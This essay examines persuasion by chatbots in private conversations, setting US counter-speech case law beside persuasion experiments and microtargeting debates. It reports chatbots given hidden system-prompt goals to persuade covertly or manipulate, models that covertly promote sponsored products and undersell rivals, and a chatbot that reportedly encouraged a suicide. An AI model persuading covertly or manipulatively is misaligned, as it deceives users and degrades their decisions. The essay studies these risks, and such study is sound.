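# Persuasion in Private AI Conversations, Where No One Else Can Reply

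## Counter-speech, persuasion and the private chat session

Counter-speech is speech that answers false or harmful speech, and its defenders offer it as the alternative to restriction. For example, if a candidate lies, a rival or a newspaper can point out the lie, and the audience can decide after hearing both. This only works if someone other than the listener can hear the speaker. That is usually not possible in a private session, a conversation between one person and a chatbot that no third party sees while it happens. The chatbot may argue a bad case very well, and only the user is in a position to object.

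### Where the idea comes from

In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and several other Russian immigrants, who had scattered leaflets in New York against American intervention in Russia. They had been charged under the Sedition Act of 1918 and faced twenty years in prison, according to the National Constitution Center. In his *Dissent in Abrams v. United States* (1919), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended "free trade in ideas", arguing that the best test of a thought's truth is whether it can win acceptance in competition with others. The "marketplace of ideas" metaphor comes from this dissent. Holmes was describing how a society finds things out over time, and he said little about who would reply to whom.

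Eight years later, in *Whitney v. California*, Justice Louis Brandeis turned the thought into a remedy. The Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped to found a communist party in California. Brandeis agreed with the result for technical reasons, but his opinion otherwise reads like a dissent. First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks* reprints the central passage, where Brandeis gives the remedy for falsehood as "more speech, not enforced silence". People who quote the line often drop its condition, "If there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". Brandeis would have allowed repression in an emergency. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case* contrasts Holmes's abstract defense of speech with Brandeis's more definite one, which rested on the public discussion that citizens of a democracy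 owe one another. The National Constitution Center traces *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) back to this opinion. *Brandenburg* established that American governments may generally punish advocacy only when the speaker aims at immediate lawbreaking and is likely to bring it about.

The bluntest statement of the counter-speech argument comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made that lie a crime, but the Court struck the act down. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a plurality (four of the nine justices, the largest group behind the result), quoted both Holmes and Brandeis and wrote, "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." Kennedy could cite an example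 from the case, since a fellow board member had called on Alvarez to resign. According to the U.S. Courts' summary, the plurality thought that public contempt for such lies might even strengthen respect for the medal.

The principle has limits. The U.S. Supreme Court has long allowed governments to restrict a few kinds of speech because of their content, including fraud, defamation, incitement and true threats. Kennedy refused to add a general exception for falsehood.

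Leaflets, party organising and a public board meeting all have bystanders, so the justices did not need to consider persuasion without them. But in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a case about a lawyer soliciting accident victims in person, the Court treated the lack of a chance for rebuttal as a reason to allow regulation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) treats the two as separate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from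 Google DeepMind, defines persuasion more broadly, to include both manipulation and "rational persuasion" (facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence). The broader definition is more useful for reading experiments, because most of them record that people changed their minds but cannot distinguish which kind of influence changed them.

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation without requiring intent, unlike older philosophical definitions. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade that person's decision-making. This avoids the question of whether a language model intends anything. It also makes deception only one form of manipulation, since playing on somebody's guilt can be manipulative without any false statement.

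El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body. Suppose the coach is a gym chain's chatbot. It tells a user, correctly, that regular exercise lowers blood pressure, and then that they will hate the photographs from their sister's wedding unless they start now. A reader of the transcript could argue that the second remark is a fair reminder of something the user said they cared about, or that it exploits an insecurity. Now suppose the gym has also told the chatbot to sell annual contracts and to hide that goal. The transcript is the same, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, treats transparent goals as part of rational persuasion, and by that standard even the remark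 about blood pressure looks suspect.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt to persuade them succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the person changes their mind and ends up worse off. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is convinced by good arguments to cook a nutritious meal for a child, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

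### What happens in a chat session

The software behind a chatbot usually gives the language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The provider, the company that runs the model, writes the system prompt for its own app. When a business, campaign or other organisation sets up a chatbot on a provider's model, that organisation is the deployer and writes its own system prompt. At each turn, the software sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message. The model generates its reply from all of this text, so a single hidden instruction can influence every answer in the conversation.

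Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how much can depend on the system prompt. The researchers used it to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of persuading the participant to take one side of a question about public policy, money or health. In one condition, they also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they left the techniques out and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants saw an ordinary chat window in both conditions.

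Many chatbots also have memory. The model usually doesn't change between conversations, but the provider's software saves notes or old exchanges and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues see a particular risk in long interactions, because persuasion can proceed in steps too small to notice. They also point to the back-and-forth, which lets a model, unlike a leaflet, adjust its approach to each thing the user says.

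A private AI conversation normally leaves a log. The provider usually holds it, the deployer may keep a copy, and the user can reread the conversation but not the system prompt. The conversation is private in the sense that nobody else is watching at the time, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that the vast number of conversations also lack human review later. Some conversations may leave no stored log. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a service named Private Intelligence, which can carry out safety review without storing the content, according to 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese account of the launch event. A person who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine also leaves no provider log, so oversight that relies on the provider's records can't cover those conversations.

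### How many people, and how many ask about politics

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million earlier in the year, The Keyword reported in *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. In the United States, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). In a February survey of 5,119 people, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily, 13% get news from chatbots, and one in ten turn to them for emotional support.

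Deliberate political use is much rarer. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed shortly before the November 2026 midterms were using chatbots for information about those elections. That is still roughly 20 million people. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis, gives Pew's breakdown by age, which was 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older ones. Within the 8%, three quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 40% asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote, and 71% were checking whether something they had read or heard elsewhere was accurate. For this last group the chatbot was the source of counter-speech, so it matters more whether anyone can correct the chatbot.

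Pew's figure is a better guide to what people did than the higher figure in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). That report cites a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Respondents were stating plans six months before the election, and Change Research had recruited them through online advertisements and text messages. Pew's figure probably still understates exposure, since someone who asks about rent or vaccines can encounter a political argument without looking for one.

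### Four possible persuaders

When a chatbot changes somebody's mind, the change could have served the aims of any of at least four parties, and the evidence for each is found in a different place.

The clearest case is a deployer with a goal, such as a campaign that wants votes or a shop that wants sales. The deployer puts the goal in the system prompt, where an investigator with access could read it. Persuasion by chatbot may also cost less than conventional methods. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by conventional methods.

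The provider may also have aims of its own, or may sell access to advertisers who do. Because the provider trains the model and also writes its default instructions, a bias in the provider's favour need not appear in any prompt. The visible case so far is mild. Early in 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT in the United States. According to The Keyword, they were clearly labelled and appeared below the replies. Users would find it much harder to spot a reply that itself favoured the advertiser.

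Models can persuade people without being instructed to, through tendencies they pick up in training, such as agreeing with the user or favouring one sort of answer. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him. When there are no written instructions to find, an investigator has to look for a pattern in the model's behaviour, often across many conversations.

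The last candidate is the user. People pay coaches to talk them into exercising, and El-Sayed and colleagues note wide demand for software that does the same, for instance in weight management and education. A student may ask for the strongest case against their own opinion. The transcripts of these conversations contain the user's request and consent, but a monitor that flagged every persuasive reply would still flag them.

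Real cases can combine them. The user who asks the gym's chatbot for a push has invited persuasion, though hardly the annual contract.

### How experiments report an effect

Most of the evidence about chatbot persuasion comes from one basic design. Researchers ask participants how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and assign them at random either to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that does not. Then they ask again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the estimated effect is the difference at the end:

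$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{chatbot}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average agreement afterwards. If the chatbot group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8, which researchers commonly describe as a shift of 8 percentage points. Simon's gloss on a shift of about 10 points, the average in the largest study in the field, is a drinker who walks into a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

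Other studies use different scales, say 1 to 7, and points on one scale mean nothing on another. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{effect}}{\text{SD}}$$

If the standard deviation (SD) is 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 SD. On a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 12.5 points, the same shift is 0.8 SD. So a large effect in SDs can reflect a modest shift on a topic with little disagreement.

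An average also doesn't show who moved. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move at all, which are very different results for an election.

The choice of control group matters at least as much. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, just as the chatbot did. The comparison therefore isolates what conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same chatbot might well have shown a larger effect if the control group had read nothing. Akbulut and colleagues also went beyond opinions by letting participants commit themselves, first in principle and then with money.

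The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant who moved from 40 to 55 may have been responding to a good argument, a trick or both. To study manipulation, they had to count the manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages separately, and that count did not consistently predict how far participants moved.

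## Why a rebuttal rarely reaches a private conversation

Suppose a message has shifted someone's opinion. Before counter-speech can undo the shift, several things have to happen in order. Someone other than the listener has to see the claim and take the trouble to answer it. The answer has to reach the same listener, and it has to get there before they vote, buy or sign. Then the listener has to weigh it instead of scrolling past. Even a rebuttal that gets this far usually reverses only part of the effect. The share of the effect undone is therefore a product:

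$$U = p_{\text{see}} \times p_{\text{answer}} \times p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{in time}} \times p_{\text{weigh}} \times r$$

Each $p$ is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and $r$ is the share of the effect that a rebuttal reverses once the listener has considered it. Because the terms multiply, their product is small if any one step nearly always fails, even when the others usually succeed.

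*The Varieties of Counterspeech and Censorship on Social Media* (Nunziato, 2021) provides some evidence about $r$. It cites surveys of more than 10,000 people in which 40% answered inaccurately after reading a correction, against 68% without one. That is a drop of about two fifths, so the table below uses $r = 0.4$. Every other number in the table is illustrative. The targeted advertisement dates from before 2018, when the big platforms began to publish archives of political ads.

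| | Television advertisement | Public post | Targeted advertisement | Private session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else sees the claim | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Someone answers it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The answer reaches the same listener | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| It arrives before the listener acts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The listener weighs it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share a weighed rebuttal reverses | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
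| **Share of the effect undone** | **7.2%** | **3.5%** | **0.28%** | **0.005%** |

On these numbers, a rebuttal leaves more than nine tenths of a television advertisement's effect in place, so counter-speech already works poorly on television. The share that a rebuttal undoes in a private session is about 1,400 times smaller, mostly because nobody else sees the claim. Even if the guess about witnesses is ten times too low, rebuttals undo only 0.05% of the private session's effect.

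### Private talk between people

The last column could equally describe two friends talking in private. Free-speech theory has never required private talk to be open to replies from outsiders, and hardly anyone would want it to. This objection is right about the individual listener, because a user misled about a tax by a chatbot is no worse off than someone misled by a relative.

Friends' errors mostly cancel out across many conversations because friends get things wrong for their own reasons and in different directions. If a million unrelated conversations each push someone by 5 points in effectively random directions, average opinion typically moves by about 0.005 of a point. If a million AI sessions under one instruction each push someone by 1 point in the same direction, average opinion moves by a full point. A million sessions is not many for ChatGPT. People also know roughly where a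 brother-in-law stands and can allow for it, but they can't allow for a system prompt they have never read.

Organised persuasion by humans is somewhere in between. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes platforms on which volunteers hold two-way text conversations with voters at scale. If those volunteers work from a shared script, then AI is not the first to give many private conversations a common author. But thousands of people would have read that script, and any of them could show it to a reporter, whereas perhaps only a handful of employees ever read a deployer's system prompt.

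Scale also helps the critics in one way. If each session has a 1% chance of being noticed by someone else, at least one of 1,000 sessions will almost certainly be noticed. A user posts a screenshot, a journalist reports on it, and later users are warier. But the 990 or so people whose sessions nobody noticed may never hear about it, and one screenshot can't show whether the reply came from an instruction or was a fluke.

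Users also read the news and talk to colleagues. In Pew's pre-election survey, most people who consulted chatbots about the midterms were checking something they had come across elsewhere. So a public rebuttal can reach a user even though its author never saw the session. For a common false claim about vaccines, suppose, again for illustration, a 0.9 chance that somebody has published a rebuttal, a 0.2 chance that it reaches this user, and a 0.5 chance that it does so in time. With the last two rows of the table unchanged, the share undone is 1.8%, which is about half the figure for a public post and 360 times the figure for a direct reply to the private session.

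Other sources are a real safeguard for familiar claims, but a poor one for claims about the user's own circumstances. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant that a rent-control measure would make their landlord sell the building, and no newspaper will have covered that building. A chatbot instructed to oppose the measure could also give the tenant reasons, in advance, to discount the articles they were likely to see.

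### A lawyer at the bedside

Judges have dealt before with private persuasion that a rebuttal was unlikely to reach. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978). In February 1974, the postmaster's brother in Montville, Ohio, told a lawyer named Ohralik that a car accident had put Carol McClintock, an 18-year-old Ohralik knew slightly, in hospital.

Ohralik visited Carol's parents, who were afraid that her injured passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, would sue them. He told them that Ohio law ruled this out. Then he went to the hospital, where Carol lay in traction, and asked her to sign an agreement. She wanted to talk to her parents first. He returned to them with a tape recorder under his raincoat and went through their insurance policy, which would pay each young woman up to $12,500 because the other driver had no insurance. By then Carol had called to say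 he could go ahead. Two days later she signed a contract that gave him a third of whatever she recovered.

Ohralik visited Wanda, also 18, uninvited on the day she came home from hospital, with the recorder hidden again. He gave her a "little tip" about the insurance money. She said she did not really understand what was going on, then accepted his offer with "O.K.", the word he had told her to use. When he telephoned the next day, her mother tried to cancel the agreement. He insisted it was binding and later demanded $2,466.66 to give up his claim. Carol also dismissed him, and he sued her for breach of contract. She paid him $4,166.66 to settle. After both women complained, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended him indefinitely.

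Ohralik argued that his visits did the same job as a lawyer's newspaper advertisement, which the Court had protected a year earlier. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed. He wrote that a reader can choose whether to act on an advertisement, whereas a lawyer in the room can present one side and press for an immediate answer, with no opportunity for "counter-education" by the bar, supervisors or people close to the client. He quoted Brandeis's line from *Whitney*, "the fitting remedy for evil counsels is good ones", but found it of little use where circumstances allow no remedy. He also worried that a state could hardly enforce its rules if it had to show actual harm each time, because the lawyer and the client are often the only witnesses. The Court therefore let Ohio punish solicitation in circumstances likely to cause harm, without evidence that either woman had suffered any.

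Powell's account of the setting is slightly too bleak, since both women had people close to them. Carol consulted her parents, but Ohralik had already explained the matter to them. Wanda's mother objected, but a day too late. Ohralik held the only recording, and Wanda testified that it left out his opening remarks, in which he said he was a lawyer and already represented Carol. A provider's log of a chat is a better record, but like Ohralik, the provider may be the party whose conduct is in question, and the user's copy lacks the system prompt.

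### Letters and accountants

Later cases narrowed the ruling. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), a lawyer wanted to send people facing foreclosure a letter that said, "Call NOW, don't wait." Kentucky prohibited letters targeting people the lawyer knew needed legal help. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a state could not ban such letters outright if they were truthful. Justice William Brennan read *Ohralik* as resting on the pressure a lawyer can exert in person and the difficulty of finding out afterwards what happened. A letter raises less concern on both counts because the recipient can put it in a drawer and the state can require the lawyer to file a copy with an agency.

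Brennan accepted that a personalised letter carries a greater risk of deception, because the reader may think the lawyer knows more about their case than he does. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought filing the letters was not enough. She reasoned that even if a regulator reviewed them, other lawyers would rarely see them, so the writer's concern for his reputation among colleagues would restrain him less.

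The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) deals with privacy more directly. Scott Fane, an accountant, had found clients in New Jersey by telephoning business executives. He then moved to Florida, where the state's accountancy board prohibited the practice. The board defended its rule partly by arguing that such contacts happen in private offices and are hard to monitor. Eight of the nine justices rejected this defense. Justice Kennedy wrote that a state must show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them, and Florida had produced no studies or anecdotes. Fane's prospects were experienced executives who usually had an accountant already. They met him when it suited them, and they could hang up. O'Connor dissented again, arguing that expertise alone can overawe a client, whether or not the expert has trained in persuasion.

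So privacy alone does not justify a ban, but the Court still considers whether listeners are vulnerable. Parker (2009) notes that in 1995 it upheld a Florida rule that barred personal-injury lawyers from writing to accident victims and their families for 30 days.

### A chatbot the user can close

As far as pressure goes, a chatbot is closer to Shapero's letter than to Ohralik's visit, because users open it themselves and can close it without offending anyone. Powell drew this distinction in a footnote, noting that someone who seeks out a lawyer has chosen the time and has already had the chance to talk to family or friends. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also raises a practical doubt. In its experiments, long conversations full of information shifted political attitudes most, but the researchers could not say whether people would sit through them outside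 a study.

Still, a person who opens the gym's chatbot to ask about Sunday hours has chosen the time and the topic, but hasn't asked for a sales pitch for an annual contract. The chatbot can also answer each doubt as the user raises it, as Ohralik could and a letter can't, and it may do so better than he did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders who had strong incentives to win.

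Powell also stressed that Ohralik was doing business and that his visits involved no political expression. A state could apply this reasoning to the gym's chatbot much more easily than to one that discusses a ballot measure. Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that much of it is protected, and reports that the first court to face the question declined to decide it before the case settled. *Ohralik* is good authority for the idea that counter-speech needs an opportunity, but weak authority for banning persuasive chatbots, especially after *Edenfield*.

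A user can also ask the chatbot for the other side. If the deployer has no hidden goal, this is a better remedy than anything in the table, because the answer addresses the exact claim and reaches the user within seconds, and no third party has to see the session. But the user has to think of asking, and any slant the model picked up in training may affect both answers.

Asking a model for the other side mostly stops helping when the model has a hidden goal, because the same model argues both sides. Wanda Holbert would have had the same problem if she had asked Ohralik for the case against hiring him. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told models to promote certain products covertly, and fewer than one in ten participants could identify which ones. The study also found that the models subtly undersold the other products,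 so they did not need to oversell the sponsored ones. A user who asked such a model for the other side would get a weak version of it. These experiments involved purchases, however, and people may be more alert to a slanted account of a political party they already support.

### Advertisements that opponents never saw

Before chatbots, people had a similar dispute over microtargeting, in which a platform uses data about people's habits to show an advertisement to a narrow group. Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign used Facebook "dark posts", which only the recipients could see, to discourage likely Clinton supporters from voting, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Open up the black box of political advertising*. The campaign's digital director, Brad Parscale, said the attraction was that "only the people we want to see it, see it". Nunziato quotes both Parscale and Alex Stamos,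 Facebook's former security chief. Stamos said that if a campaign can show an ad to just 100 people and runs tens of thousands of ads, its opponents and the press will find it extremely difficult to call it out.

In a newspaper article, Elmendorf, Ravel and Wood described would-be critics as "rendered mute" because they did not know what a campaign had said or to whom. On broadcast television, a rival could watch the ad and then buy airtime to reach the same audience. They also pointed to the loss of deterrence, which the formula above leaves out. Political scientists have long thought that fear of a backlash keeps candidates from making openly racist appeals, and a candidate has less to fear if only racists will hear them. Expecting a rebuttal may stop a speaker from making a claim at all, and that could well matter more than the few per cent that a rebuttal repairs afterwards.

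It is unclear how many votes the ads changed. Nunziato cites a working paper that found an effect on previously unaligned voters who used Facebook regularly. Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019), in *Platform ad archives*, call the electoral impact of the foreign and Brexit-era advertising debatable.

People tried to solve this by making the ads visible again. In October 2017 three US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to keep a public record of political advertising. Facebook announced its own archive within days and opened it in May 2018, and Google and Twitter followed. Leerssen and colleagues see these voluntary archives as an attempt to stave off binding rules, but they also think archives can partly recreate the public visibility of mass media. Journalists, regulators and rival advertisers can search them, and the possibility that someone might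 search is itself a deterrent.

Wood and Ravel (2018), in *Fool Me Once*, wanted regulators to make platforms publish each ad's audience along with the ad. In the illustrative numbers, if an archive raises the chance that somebody else sees a targeted ad from 0.2 to 0.8, the share undone by rebuttal rises from 0.28% to 1.1%. If rivals can also learn who the audience was and advertise to it, raising the chance of reaching the same listener from 0.2 to 0.5, the share rises to 2.8%, not far below the figure for the public post.

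The real archives do less than this. Facebook's shows who paid for an ad, the budget, and the age, gender and location of the people who saw it. But it misses a significant part of the platform's political advertising, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), and it gives targeting data only in aggregate. A reader might learn that an advertiser aimed one ad at people interested in the broadcaster NPR and another at people interested in the reality show *Duck Dynasty*, but not which ad went to which group. Facebook's owner, Meta, keeps ads for only seven years and began deleting the oldest in 2025, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library* (2025). The EU's rules on political advertising require only five years. When Canada made registers of political ads compulsory, Google stopped selling political ads there.

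### Text that only one person reads

*Mapping Compliance* (2025) warns that political realities can diverge when a party shows different messages to different voters, and mentions AI-generated targeted content as one way this can happen. An archive can handle many versions of an ad as long as each version is fixed. If a platform shows the same version to 100,000 people, a rival can learn what all of them saw from a single entry.

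A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. If 100,000 people have sessions of ten replies each, they receive a million texts, nearly all different and each with one reader. A critic who answers one of those texts has answered one person. Searching an archive of the replies for a false sentence would miss paraphrases. It would also miss persuasion by omission, which shows only when someone compares many replies. An ad sale can trigger an archive entry, because the platform can ask the buyer to declare that the ad is political, but a chatbot can mention a candidate without any sale or declaration.

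Publishing the replies would also expose the users. Facebook's archive gives only totals for the ages of an ad's viewers, but a chat may include what someone wrote about their debts or marriage.

The system prompt stays the same across many sessions, so an archive of deployers' prompts would be the closest equivalent to an ad archive. It would show, for example, that a gym had told its chatbot to hide the sales goal, but not what the chatbot then told people or whether training had slanted its answers. To find out what chatbots say and how they are slanted, someone has to sample real conversations or run test ones.

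On television, a rival could buy time in front of the same viewers, whether or not they were suspicious, but a rival chatbot provider cannot join another provider's session with a user. It can test a competitor's chatbot and publicise what it finds, and a user can put the same question to both chatbots. Hidden instructions in one don't stop the other from contradicting it. But the user has to seek out the rebuttal, and a well-hidden instruction gives them little reason to.

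The number of chatbots also isn't a good measure of the number of independent voices. One campaign can give the same instructions to chatbots built on several providers' models, and many deployers can build on a single model and get the same learned tendencies with it. Someone who leaves the gym's chatbot to consult the one at the gym across the road may well be talking to the same model, with instructions to sell a different contract.

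## What makes a chatbot persuasive in conversation

In experiments, chatbots change people's minds mainly by making many factual claims that bear on what the other person has just said. Suppose a voter opposes a new tram line because of the cost. A human canvasser might have one or two good replies, but a chatbot can immediately bring up the cost per passenger, the terms of the loan and how shop sales changed when another city built a tram. If the voter then objects that trams are always late, it can produce half a dozen claims about that too. Some of the claims may be wrong, and the voter can hardly check them all mid-conversation.

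Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI), led two of the main sets of experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, compares chatbots with one another, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from June 2026, compares them with people.

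### Why some chatbots persuaded more than others

The *Science* experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. They involved 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, so the paper reports 76,977 participants. The system prompt specified which side the model should argue. The table shows how many points various changes added to the average shift.

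| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
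| A second model picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a plain prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The written messages alone moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points, so a leaflet could have had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Some researchers have found no gain from conversation. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that neither tailored messages nor conversations with a chatbot beat a single basic argument. Hackenburg's team had far more participants than the earlier studies that found no gain, and a small sample can easily miss a three-point difference.

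Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The versions differ in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a huge body of text. OpenAI does not publish the details, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. An update can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive even when no system prompt changes.

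Hackenburg's team also trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added a negligible 0.3 points. Choosing among possible replies worked better. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's views, then sent the reply with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so this set-up still depended on OpenAI. Anyone who wanted to avoid leaving a log with a provider would need an open reward model too.

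The researchers tried eight prompts. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an 8.3-point shift, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before offering any argument. Human canvassers have succeeded with deep canvassing, so the models may just be bad at it.

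Personal information increased persuasion less than concerns about microtargeting would suggest. In some conditions the model received the participant's age, party and ideology, along with their reasons for their view, but no version of this increased persuasion by more than one point. People tend to reveal their reasons in conversation anyway, so the experiment probably measures only the benefit of knowing them in advance.

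To see why the facts prompt did so well, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Under that prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. But the researchers randomised only the prompts, and a model told to use evidence may also write longer replies or sound more confident, which could explain some of the effect.

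### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

The 2026 experiments came closer to testing the claims themselves. Participants typed to a partner about one of ten British policy questions, for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. Members of the public acting as persuaders shifted participants' views by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The shift was 7.2 points for the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 6.9 for professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

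The most persuasive humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They reached 8.3 points, still 4.6 behind the AI. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% ended up supporting the AI's side, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more claims. They scored 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

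The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation where the unrestricted one made 37, and it was 4.2 points less persuasive. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost 7.5 points, so later claims seem to add less than early ones. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, that amount is

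$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6 \text{ points.}$$

This figure is rough, because the limits changed the length and pace of the replies as well as the number of claims. It is also hard to reconcile with the debaters' claim counts. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made fewer than five. The slower AI made more than twice as many but only matched them in persuasiveness. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or something besides claims helped them persuade. Across all the groups, though, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

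The platform also put the humans at a disadvantage by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type before their partner had replied. Campaign volunteers who text voters face neither restriction, so the AI's lead over a well-organised texting operation may be smaller than 4.6 points.

In the last experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve, because in earlier work dense information had changed political opinions more than political actions. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than setting up a monthly payment.

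### Voters in three elections

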